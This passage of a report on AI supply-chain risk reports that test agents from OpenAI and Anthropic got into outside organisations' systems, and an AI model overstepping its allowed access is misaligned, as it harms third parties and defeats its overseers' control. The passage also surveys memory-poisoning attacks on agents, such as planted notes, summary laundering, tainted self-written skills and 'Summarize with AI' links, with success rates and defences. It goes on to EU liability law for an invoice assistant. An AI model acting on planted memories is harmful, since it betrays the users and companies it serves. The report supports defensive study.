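| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stands out for rarely saving instructions about actions, but once such a memory was in its context, the model acted on it more often than not. The researchers measured this by putting the memories into the store themselves, so the last column does not show the success rate of a whole attack. When they combined all the stages, 3% to 66% of attacks led to the unwanted action on related requests, depending on the model, and at most 5% did on unrelated requests.

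They also tried the attack on live products. It planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts each on ChatGPT and Claude, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi. The attempts used attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that the products were vulnerable but not how often a new attack would succeed.

An email, like a document, can plant false information in an agent's memory. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent false information by email and calendar invitation to agents with five memory designs. One message said that a colleague's email address had changed. The agents stored about 98% of the planted messages and later acted on about 60% of them. This is higher than most of the rates Yang and colleagues report, partly because each test ended with a request chosen to match the planted message.

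ExpeL was usually the least vulnerable of the five designs. It stores accounts of past attempts and treats them as examples, so a false statement carries less authority. But this design also made it more vulnerable to ordinary injected commands. It obeyed 92% of them, while the other four designs mostly ignored them.

### Summaries and skills that agents write for themselves

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, from June 2026, identifies four channels through which outside text gets into memory:

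- The text tells the agent to remember something.
- The text looks useful, and the agent has standing instructions to save useful information.
- The agent includes the text in a summary when its context or memory fills up.
- The agent finishes a task and turns the steps it took into a reusable skill.

The study ran 3,240 attacks on two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the same model. Hermes stored 66.67% of the planted instructions on average and later followed 64.70% of those. OpenClaw stored 34.25% and followed 17.40%.

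The attack on summaries repeats one claim in different words throughout the material, because the model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. Multiplying the storage rate by the rate of later use gives its overall success:

Hermes: 0.8517 × 0.6986 ≈ 0.60

OpenClaw: 0.4510 × 0.1131 ≈ 0.05

Since the model was the same, the surrounding software explains the difference. Hermes saves memories more freely than OpenClaw and starts compacting them at 2,200 characters, less than a page of text. It then loads the saved memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw's agent sees a memory only if it decides to search for one. Loading everything helps an agent on long projects, but it also loads any saved memory an attacker has planted, without the agent having to search for it.

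Only Hermes writes its own skills. The attack added a step to 58% of them, and the agent followed that step in 62% of those cases, or 36% overall. Hermes also revises its skills after using them. Based on an analysis of this design, not a measurement, the study warns that a planted step that runs without an error will seem reliable, so later revisions may build on it.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

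The best evidence of memory manipulation in real use is still the 50 prompts that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. One prompt promoted a security vendor, and the most extreme put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory. A marketing department can add such a button without technical skill because ready-made tools produce them.

Microsoft counted attempts to influence assistants, not how many succeeded, and it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot. Its report contains no case of theft through memory. A company should expect this technique to produce biased recommendations now, and should treat payment fraud as something researchers have shown to be possible.

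The button opens the assistant with a message already filled in, as though the user had typed it, so software that trusts everything in the user's message would record the company's claim as the user's own. Administrators can search email and chat for links that open AI assistants and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Microsoft has published queries for this.

### Screening what goes in

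*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups memory defences by whether they act before the agent saves something, when it retrieves a memory, or just before a memory affects a decision.

Screening text before saving it works best on attacks that contain obvious instructions. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, the best detector caught 84% of attacks with an obvious instruction and 43% of those without one, and it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. When Torres and colleagues asked a model to spot injected instructions in their emails, it caught 85% of the blunt instructions but only 6% of the polite ones.

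False memories can make an agent's answers worse even if they contain no instructions. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, planted 360 plainly worded falsehoods in a memory benchmark, such as a claim that a user with 20 Spotify playlists had 15. They made up about 1.2% of the stored memories, yet the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. The system's four-stage screen rejected none of them, because it had no way to check facts such as how many playlists the user had.

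Instructions to the model can help, but results vary. Pulipaka and colleagues optimised a system prompt that told assistants not to form memories from outside text. With this prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none of the planted memories about behaviour and Kimi-K2.6 saved 6%. Kimi-K2.6's figure rose to 65% when the researchers let the attack adapt to the new prompt.

Torres and colleagues built a stricter check that uses two models. The first scores each proposed memory on seven points, including its source and potential for harm, and the second looks for signs that the planted text has manipulated the first. Another check screens memories when the agent retrieves them. Together, the checks cut successful attacks to below 12% on average with three of the four models tested, and to 20% with the fourth, a small Llama model. They reduced usefulness only slightly, with answer-quality scores for A-MEM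 falling by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the attackers did not adapt to the checks, and the researchers wrote the usefulness test themselves.

### Labels that software enforces

Software has to label each memory with its source when the memory is written, which it can do without judging whether the memory is true. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* found that a system that judges trust from the text gives high trust to confidently stated falsehoods. Summaries are another weak point, because the model may rewrite a supplier's claim as part of the user's own history. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this laundering, and its defence uses the platform's own records, not the wording of a summary, to determine what a memory may authorise.

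In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of labels in a simulation close to the wholesaler's situation. An assistant worked through 60 back-office sessions, paying invoices and sending reports for twenty invented companies. Each model was exposed to 150 planted items over five runs, including false bank accounts and false contacts. Motwani compared no defence, labels that the model could see, and labels that the software enforced. Under enforcement, a memory from an outside source could not start an action, and a person had to confirm any value from an outside source before the assistant used it.

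| Model | Planted items that worked: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Requests completed without asking: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
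| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

The last three columns come from runs without an attacker, so they show the effect on normal use. Each run had 105 requests and 15 genuine facts from outside sources. Under enforcement, each fact required one exchange with the user the first time the assistant needed it, which made 15 exchanges, or 14% of the number of requests. The software then stored the answer as the user's own. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts the assistant relies on, not on how many requests it handles.

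Showing labels without enforcing them often added more overhead than enforcing them. The software periodically merged notes on the same subject and gave each merged note the lowest trust level of its parts. A fact the user had confirmed could therefore become untrusted again, so careful models requested it a second time. Enforcement prevented this by keeping trusted and untrusted notes separate.

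These results make the defence look more effective than it is, for two reasons. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt, and the simulated user always knew the right answer. The 5% for Llama comes from a user who approved one bad request in ten, and it rose to 15% when the user approved half of them. A real clerk might also "confirm" an account number by looking it up in the email that contained the false one. Labels can also reduce legitimate actions far more than they did here. Motwani cites work by Cerruti and colleagues in which filtering memories by source cut legitimate actions from 93% to 53%.

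### Ranking, separation and expiry

A gentler approach is to rank trusted memories higher. Karunanidhi's system adds a weighted trust score to the similarity between the memory and the question:

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust

The user's own statements have a trust score of 0.7 and outside content has a score of 0. An outside memory therefore ranks above a trusted one whenever its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ. The product's default weights were 0.15 for trust (*w*ₜ) and 0.60 for similarity (*w*ₛ), which gives a margin of 0.175. The planted falsehoods imitated the questions and gained 0.32 in similarity, well over the margin, so they ranked above the trusted memories. Accuracy was 32% with the defence and 30% without it.

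Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 widened the margin to 0.544 and raised accuracy to 48%. But it also pushed true facts from outside down the ranking. When Karunanidhi marked all the genuine evidence as outside content and planted nothing, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of the context that memories from outside may fill, so that they neither crowd out everything else nor disappear. Nobody has tested this in that system yet.

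**Separation** keeps a memory from one user or task out of the others. Yang and colleagues tested no defences, but their mixed sequences allow an estimate of what separation by type of work would achieve. With A-MEM, the agent acted on the planted text in 22.34% of later tasks of the type it targeted and 3.54% of the rest. The overall rate of 8.24% implies that about a quarter of the tasks were of the targeted type. The other types therefore produced:

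0.75 × 0.0354 / 0.0824 ≈ 0.32, or about a third of the unwanted actions

Separating banking from travel would have prevented at most that third. The wholesaler should benefit more from separating its suppliers from one another, because its worst case is a note from one supplier that affects payments to all the others.

**Expiry** limits how long a planted memory can remain stored, but it also deletes useful facts. In Motwani's simulation, where outside notes lasted 20 sessions, the assistant lacked the right detail for between 1% and 7% of requests under enforcement. Designers should set the limit in days rather than sessions. If the wholesaler processes 400 invoices a month in separate sessions, 20 sessions is about one working day.

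### Memory rules for the accounts assistant

The payment tool already takes bank details from the register, so a false account number in memory can no longer redirect a payment. A note could still do harm by telling the assistant to send payment confirmations to a stranger or to hurry a certain supplier's invoices through. The wholesaler could adopt these rules:

| Stage | Rule | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
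| Writing | The software records the email or clerk behind every note. The assistant cannot save notes about bank details, approvals or checks. | Clerks must ask for such changes through the register or the policy folder |
| Keeping | Notes from a supplier's mail apply only to that supplier, expire after 60 days and never merge with clerks' notes. | Clerks repeat details that come up once a year |
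| Retrieving | A payment session loads clerks' notes and at most two notes from the supplier concerned. | The assistant sometimes misses a useful note |
| Acting | A clerk confirms an outside note before it first affects a payment or a message. | A few minutes for each new fact |
| Deleting | When a clerk deletes a note, the software also deletes every summary and skill that drew on it. | Some harmless notes go too |

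The software should also treat any session that loads an unconfirmed outside note as if it had read supplier mail, which closes the gap in the reply rule. It should never treat text that a link filled in as text a clerk typed.

Confirmation takes the most time, but mainly at the start. A clerk might spend three minutes checking each outside fact the assistant relies on, either against the register or by calling a number already on file. At that rate, 60 facts in the first month would take three hours, and ten new facts in each later month would take half an hour. The assistant should ask for confirmation only when a note would change what it does, so that clerks keep reading the requests.

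The accounts manager is a sensible owner for the memory, provided that IT gives the manager a switch to turn it off. An invoice assistant can do most of its work from the register, the purchase orders and the mailbox. If clerks hardly notice a week without memory, the wholesaler can leave it off and skip the rest of the table.

If the memory stays on, the wholesaler should test it in a copy that already holds a few months of ordinary notes, because an empty one gives misleading results, and should repeat the test from scratch several times. When Yang and colleagues tested A-MEM with a full memory, the planted note had no effect in 69% of sequences, so one clean run is weak evidence that the memory is safe. At that rate, a tester would need eight separate runs of about 20 tasks each to have a 95% chance of seeing the note work at least once.

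## Assigning responsibility among suppliers, deployers and users

The wholesaler can put the accounts manager in charge of memory because it controls both the manager's job and the memory switch. Most other paths in its register pass through at least one more company. If planted content stays unused on such a path for months, the company that could have kept it out, the people who could notice it and the company that loses money are often different, and their contracts cover different periods.

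### One email, several contracts

In the session described earlier, a false email in a supplier's name led the accounts assistant to skip the check against the supplier register, and a clerk approved the payment. Suppose the contractor trained on that session and delivered a new version of the assistant on day 180. On day 290, the new version skips the same check and pays €4,800 on a false invoice from a different attacker.

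IT could have prevented this by leaving sessions with outside mail out of the export, and the contractor could have prevented it by screening those sessions. A clerk closing the month's accounts is most likely to notice the loss, but knows nothing about training data. The wholesaler loses the money. Under its contract, it has 90 days after each delivery to report faults, so its deadline was day 270, which was 20 days too early. The faulty version stays in use until day 360. If the contractor pools logs from several customers, the victim could be a company that has no contract with the wholesaler and has never heard of the supplier.

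Companies often can't see all of their AI supply chain. In a survey for Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), 78% of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of it. The survey covered only 18 people from 13 organisations, so 78% is about 14 people, and all the participants were already interested enough in the subject to attend a workshop on it.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a company using AI may not know about a risk. The supplier may keep it confidential, the supplier may not know about it either, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' products work together. Better disclosure solves only the first problem. The wholesaler's free-text box for supplier remarks is an example of the third, because it was harmless until IT connected it to a tool whose results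 the model reads.

### Three handoffs, all in one direction

Batzolis and colleagues identified three points at which responsibility passes from one party to the next. To find them, they mapped three sets of rules onto their lifecycle model: the EU's AI Act, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard that organisations can be certified against.

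| Handoff | What the first party should pass on | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Data team to model developers | Records of origin, bias assessments, consent documents, a summary of the training data | Developers build on data they did not collect |
| Model developers to distribution | Declaration of conformity, technical documentation, descriptions of the model | The provider releases the model and becomes answerable to regulators |
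| Provider to deployer | Information the deployer needs to run the system | The deployer takes on oversight, logging and telling people that they are dealing with AI |

Batzolis and colleagues consider the second handoff the most important, because nobody further along can make up for missing documentation. The third handoff causes at least as much trouble for lasting influence, because the deployer becomes responsible for a system whose basic design choices it never saw, while the provider keeps only the duties to monitor the system and help with incidents.

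The paper also oversimplifies the third handoff. It assigns human oversight and logging to the deployer under Articles 14 and 12 of the AI Act, but those articles govern how the provider designs a high-risk system. The deployer's duties to appoint supervisors and keep logs are in Article 26. If the software can't record which email led to a payment, the deployer can't fix that by keeping its logs carefully.

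All three handoffs follow the path from data to use. The session in the example above went the other way, from the wholesaler that deployed the system to the contractor that trains models, so it needs a fourth handoff. The wholesaler would tell the contractor which sessions contain outside text, and the contractor would accept responsibility for choosing which sessions to use.

### What the provision count can support

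Batzolis and colleagues also sorted provisions by what they do. A decision-shaping provision affects a choice such as which data to collect, while an evidence-producing one requires a document, log or report. Of 33 provisions tied to particular stages, 11 belong to the data and model stages, and the paper counts 10 of those as decision-shaping. It counts all 22 provisions at later stages as evidence-producing. It concludes that a company can meet every later requirement even if nobody outside the company has verified its early decisions, and by then any effects of poisoned data are already in the model's weights.

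The conclusion is plausible, but the count supports it only weakly. The researchers chose the provisions, assigned them to stages and sorted them by type, and they call the mapping interpretive. They don't report that anyone else repeated the sorting. The classifications by stage and by type also overlap. Their examples of decision-shaping provisions concern data selection, alignment strategy and capability limits, which are early activities by definition, while their examples of evidence-producing provisions are documentation, logging and reporting, which mostly come later.

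The paper also contradicts itself. It describes the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models (Articles 53 to 55) as producing evidence, but two of those duties, the training-data summary and adversarial testing, are among the 11 early provisions. If both produce evidence, at most 9 of the 11 can shape decisions.

Other classifications are debatable too. NIST's two early provisions on measurement arguably produce evidence. Among the later provisions, Article 14 affects how a provider designs a system, and three others cover how to treat risks, when to release a system and how to oversee it. Moving all of these gives:

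- Early: 6 or 7 of 11 shape decisions, or 55% to 64%.
- Late: 4 of 22 shape decisions, or 18%.

The published totals of 11 early provisions and 22 late ones are also uncertain. Counting every listed article and clause separately gives 11 and 24, while counting each range of articles as one gives 10 and 22.

The general pattern still holds after the recount, but the split is no longer near-perfect. The paper also claims that enforcement is absent at the early stages, which is wrong for the AI Act. Once the Act's rules on training data for high-risk systems apply, providers that break them can be fined. The Commission can already fine providers of general-purpose models for breaching Articles 53 to 55. The mapping does support a narrower concern, that customers and regulators receive less evidence about early choices than about later ones.

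### The case for each party

A good argument for making the deployer primarily responsible is that it decides whether to use the system. The wholesaler chose to let software pay invoices, and it set the €5,000 limit and connected the mailbox. It also saves on wages when the assistant works well. A supplier whose invoice goes unpaid also needs one company to complain to, and its complaint would go unresolved if the wholesaler could send it to a contractor, a tool vendor and a model provider in turn.

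Reed and colleagues take a moderate form of this position. They argue that the regulated company using the AI should remain the "primary responsible actor", but that regulators should also give suppliers duties according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft, which sells AI models and cloud services, funded the work. Suppliers benefit when customers remain primarily responsible, though the paper's proposals would also add to the duties of companies like Microsoft.

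Responsibility is hard to assign when a risk is hard to foresee. Employers are legally responsible for their staff, and companies for their machines, but Reed and colleagues note that this responsibility usually depends on which risks they could foresee and what precautions they took. The wholesaler can foresee a false email, but it can't reasonably foresee a backdoor that a stranger planted in a web crawl two years earlier, and its accounts department couldn't remove the backdoor by being more careful.

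Responsibility can also be assigned according to control. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an "accountability horizon" beyond which a company sees little of the chain, and argues that accountability should follow the control each party actually has, whatever the contracts say. This would prevent a strong supplier from using its standard terms to push a duty onto a customer who cannot carry it out.

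Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, apply this idea to whoever builds the software around a model. They had a small model look for nine faults planted in a program. With the full surrounding software, it found all nine. The model alone found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program, though it pointed to the right line for two. The researchers had refined the software against those same nine faults, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other programs. The earlier comparison of the agent programs Hermes and OpenClaw is better evidence that the surrounding software matters. Both used the same model, but planted memories took hold much more often in Hermes, so the design of the memory software, which the model's provider did not control, made a large difference.

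Control is harder to use as a test of responsibility when it passes from one party to another. The contractor controls which sessions it trains on, IT controls the export, and after release only IT can switch the assistant off. Each could say that the other had the last chance to prevent the loss. A supplier could also avoid duties by giving up control, for example by publishing its model's weights. Riegler and colleagues therefore add foreseeability as a criterion, and they would have a provider do more testing before release if it will have no control afterwards. They also cite a proposal under which providers must disclose more as their customers' control falls.

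The main argument for putting more responsibility on the provider is that only the provider can inspect the training data and the training process. It can fix a fault once for thousands of customers, who could not each examine a web crawl themselves. A provider that bore more of the losses would also have a reason to spend money on prevention.

Experts tend to favour this view. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing other people's reasons. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. They rated seven kinds of actor on 24 AI risks, using scales from 1 to 5.

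| Actor | Responsibility for addressing risks | Vulnerability to them |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI developers | 4–5 | Mostly 3–4 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 | – |
| Members of the public affected by AI | 2–3 | 4–5 |
| Users of AI | At most moderate | 4–5 |

These are typical median ratings across most of the risks. The dash marks a rating that the paper's text does not state.

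The study is good evidence that specialists want developers and governments to do most of the work of addressing AI risks, but it doesn't establish who should pay for a false invoice. Its responsibility scale combined whether an actor can address a risk, whether it should, and whether its inaction would let the harm happen. The provider scores highly on all three for risks that enter through pretraining, but may score low on the ability to address risks that enter through memory. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so more data would not settle it. The panel also considered risks as different as job losses and weapons, and many participants already worked on AI risk.

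Making the provider responsible also leaves a gap, because the provider never sees the wholesaler's mailbox or tool list. Its tests show only what its own testers managed to get the model to do, and Riegler and colleagues point out that a customer with different software may get it to do more.

These positions conflict less if a contract separates the duty to act from the duty to compensate. The wholesaler can answer to its suppliers first, then recover money from whichever company controlled the path, but only if the law or a contract gives it a claim against that company. The law mostly gives it no such claim in the case of the accounts assistant.

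### Which laws apply, and from when

The EU has three relevant laws, and their duties begin on different dates.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Applies from | Effect on the accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 54 | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; enforceable by the Commission since 2 August 2026 | The model provider owes the contractor documentation |
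| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable of those models | The same dates | The provider has testing, security and reporting duties |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Companies that change high-risk systems or supply parts for them | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products | None while it only handles invoices |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | In practice, the same dates as Article 25 | None while it only handles invoices |
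| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Makers of software and connected devices | 11 September 2026 | May cover software the wholesaler installs |
| Cyber Resilience Act, support and most other duties | The same makers | 11 December 2027 | The same |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | Products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 | Does not cover the wholesaler's lost money |

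The later AI Act dates come from an amendment the European Union adopted in 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the Act's main chapter on high-risk systems in the listed uses. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, but they concern only high-risk systems, so they can have little effect before the classification rules apply.

Most of these duties depend on whether a system is high-risk. The listed high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing, but not paying invoices. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The accounts assistant can therefore move large sums without being subject to most of the Act.

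That would change if the wholesaler used it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a company becomes a system's provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the use of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The amended article requires the original provider to share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and to give access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly stated that its system was not to become high-risk, which a supplier can do with one sentence in its terms.

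Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools and services. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. The requirement can therefore cover a vendor's payment tool but not an open-source library. Even where a supplier has a duty to share known failure modes, that duty does not help with a backdoor nobody has found.

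Article 53 is more useful to the contractor now. It requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, explain each model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. The summary can name the main sources of training text without showing whether they included a particular page. Providers of many open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep documentation and inform those companies. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 54 makes providers outside the EU appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 adds testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity duties for models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models.

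Fine-tuning is unlikely to make the contractor a model provider. Riegler and colleagues cite Commission guidance that sets the threshold at roughly a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and fine-tuning on a few thousand invoices takes far less. The contractor can still be the provider of the finished *system*, because it developed the assistant and supplied it under its own name. Its role is clearer than in the case that worries Riegler and colleagues, where someone builds software around a model for internal use and never puts it on the market.

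For high-risk systems, Articles 72 and 73 come closest to addressing lasting influence. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. But serious incidents are events such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. A planted note that costs a company €4,800 would not count, even if the same note were in a thousand other systems.

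Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act works best when a system has a clear boundary at deployment, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company has one role. An agent that learns from its mail fits none of these conditions well.

### The dispute over testing

A separate dispute is whether the AI Act applies before a model is released. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' systems during tests, the Commission's AI Office asked both companies for documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both had already supplied some voluntarily, but that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption covers testing. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the central question is whether the Act covers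 models that escape a test environment.

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. This supports the companies' position, because an unreleased model seems to be exactly what lawmakers meant to exclude. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act defines this as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. An accidental connection to the internet fits that definition poorly.

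The Commission's better argument rests on Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. The reference to development would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. A company could reply that it becomes a provider only by putting a model on the market, so an internal research model might have no provider in the legal sense. The exemption is much harder to claim for a model that customers were already using when it was tested.

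Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Until someone settles the question, an outside organisation harmed by a test agent should not rely on the AI Act. It also has no contract with the developer, so its remaining options are ordinary claims for damage and laws against unauthorised access to computers.

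### Updates, defects and lost money

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Makers must handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. When they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Riegler and colleagues note that Article 13(5) also requires a maker to check the components it builds in, including free ones. The maker can't pass the whole responsibility back to the components' developers.

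Five years would cover every path in the wholesaler's register that has a fixed lifetime, since the longest of these lasts 730 days. But the duty covers vulnerabilities in the product, and it is unclear whether a false note in a customer's memory store counts as one. The missing control that let an email become a trusted note more plausibly does. The Act also generally does not cover a service that the customer reaches only over the internet, so the hosted model and the vendor's payment server may both fall outside it.

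The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for harm from a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It handles defects that arise after sale better than the other laws do. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes that defence when the defect comes from a software update, a missing security update or a connected service within the manufacturer's control. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. An attacker's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

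Suppose a home assistant reads a web page, saves an instruction planted there and deletes a family's photographs six months later. If a court finds that the assistant lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, the family could claim for the lost data even though the instruction arrived after the sale. A company that modifies a product could face a similar claim. Riegler and colleagues explain that, under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it also becomes a manufacturer.

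The wholesaler cannot claim under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, for injury, damage to property or lost data, and the directive excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. Money that a company pays to the wrong account is a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover. The directive is the law best designed to deal with influence on a system after its sale, but it excludes companies, the typical victims of invoice fraud.

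### Standards, cloud schemes and US commitments

ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223, divides work among developers, system operators and data custodians. These roles fit lasting influence fairly well. For example, the purchasing department would be the custodian of the supplier register even though IT runs the assistant. The standard requires developers to test a major update as if it were a new version, and recommends that they help operators prepare for changes, for instance by offering previews and versions that stay unchanged. A deployer can copy these provisions into a contract. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law refers to it, and it does not determine who pays.

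Under the shared-responsibility schemes that cloud companies use, the company secures its buildings, machines and basic software, while customers secure their own accounts, settings and data. The company takes on more of the security tasks when it runs more of the software. Customers find these schemes useful because they can see before an incident which tasks are theirs.

The table's row for customer data is its weak point when applied to an AI system. That row would cover supplier mail, saved notes and the retrieval index, so the wholesaler, as the customer, would be responsible for whatever they contain. But the contractor decided that the software could turn mail into notes, and that decision caused the risk. A better scheme would assign responsibility at the points where each path writes and reads content. The contractor would be responsible for which content can enter memory and what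 it can affect, and the wholesaler would be responsible for the notes its clerks confirm.

In the United States, a developer's duties can come from an agreement with the government. In June 2026, an export-control order led Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. Riegler and colleagues report that the government lifted the order on 30 June after its researchers tested the models' safeguards. The conditions covered detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity. Such commitments may improve security for everyone, but customers have no claim if the developer breaks them. The episode also showed that customers can lose access to a model for reasons they cannot influence.

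### Who prevents, detects, repairs and pays

The table applies these rules to the accounts assistant. It assumes ordinary supply contracts and an assistant that handles only invoices.

| Path | Prevents | Detects | Repairs | Pays | Rule on who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory | Contractor, by labelling sources; accounts manager, by setting limits | Clerks | IT, using the contractor's deletion function | Wholesaler | **None** |
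| 2. Session logs | IT, by limiting the export; contractor, by screening | Contractor, by testing the next version | Contractor, by retraining | Wholesaler or another customer | **None** |
| 3. Supplier mail | Contractor's filters; accounts manager | Clerks | Mail administrator | Wholesaler, unless it can recover from the sender | Fraud and contract law, if anyone can find the sender |
| 4. Supplier remarks | IT | Purchasing | Purchasing deletes the text; IT blocks the field | Wholesaler | Not needed, since the wholesaler controls the path |
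| 5. Payment tool's description | Vendor; IT, by accepting only the approved version | IT, when the hash changes | Vendor restores it; IT disconnects the tool | Vendor up to its contract limit, then wholesaler | **None** beyond the contract |
| 6. Policy documents | Each file's owner | Finance director | Finance director | Wholesaler | Not needed, since the wholesaler controls the path |
| 7. Fine-tuning examples | Contractor | Contractor; IT at the release test | Contractor | Contractor if careless, otherwise wholesaler | Partly settled by the contractor's duty of care |
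| 8. Pretraining text | Provider | Provider, if anyone | Provider; contractor can change models | Wholesaler | **None** |

No general rule assigns responsibility in four of the eight rows, where one company has the best chance to prevent the harm and another bears most of the loss. The clerks appear only under detection. A clerk who approves a bad payment is operating a control that the wholesaler designed, and Reed and colleagues say the company is responsible for using training and procedures to stop approval from becoming a formality. Charging the loss to the clerk would mainly discourage staff from reporting mistakes.

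For the payment tool, the contract's liability cap matters more than the wording of the promise. Software suppliers often cap their liability at a year's fees. Under such a cap, if the tool costs €6,000 a year and a changed description causes 20 wrong payments of €4,000, the wholesaler loses €80,000 and recovers at most €6,000. The wholesaler could ask for a higher cap that applies only when the vendor changes the tool without notice. The vendor may agree to this more readily than to a higher cap for everything, because it can avoid the risk by sending an email.

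The session logs need a longer claim period. The contract could let the wholesaler claim for as long as any version trained on its logs is in use and for 90 days afterwards, rather than for 90 days from delivery. In the example, that would extend the deadline from day 270 to day 450. The contractor will probably charge more for this or stop training on the logs. Stopping would prevent attacks through that training, but the next version would have fewer recent examples to learn from.

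For memory, the contractor could accept losses caused when the software drops a source label or fails to delete a note, while the wholesaler bears losses from notes its clerks confirmed. The contract should also require the software to record who confirmed each note, since this split depends on that record.

The provider is unlikely to negotiate with a mid-sized wholesaler. The contractor may be able to get the provider to promise prompt warning if it discovers poisoned training data, along with the right to end the contract without a penalty. The wholesaler would still bear the loss. It can insure against that loss, if the policy covers payments that software made without a person's approval, or lower the €5,000 limit to an amount it can afford to lose.

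## Verifying that each party has done its part

The wholesaler's contract can require the contractor to screen session logs and the vendor to announce changes. If either skips the work, invoices still go through and it may be months before anyone notices. The wholesaler therefore needs evidence it can check beforehand. Suppliers can offer several kinds, but each supports a narrower claim than a buyer would like.

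| Evidence | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature | This is the file the signer released | The signer released a poisoned file |
| Build or training attestation | The signer recorded these inputs, steps and outputs | Poisoned inputs, or an intruder in control of the recording |
| AI bill of materials | The supplier declared these parts | Missing or mislabelled parts |
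| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip was running this code at this time | Harmful behaviour in the approved code or weights |
| Behavioural test | The behaviour did not appear in these trials | Behaviour on any other input |

Buyers can easily mistake one kind of evidence for another. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes deciding in advance what each source of evidence can be used to prove. For example, a bill of materials cannot count as proof that a system meets its requirements, and a language model's review cannot count as a check by an independent organisation. Under the proposal, one failed test also outweighs any number of passes for the same claim, so a supplier cannot prove a claim by repeating a test until it passes, provided that the supplier hands over all its results.

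### One signed training record

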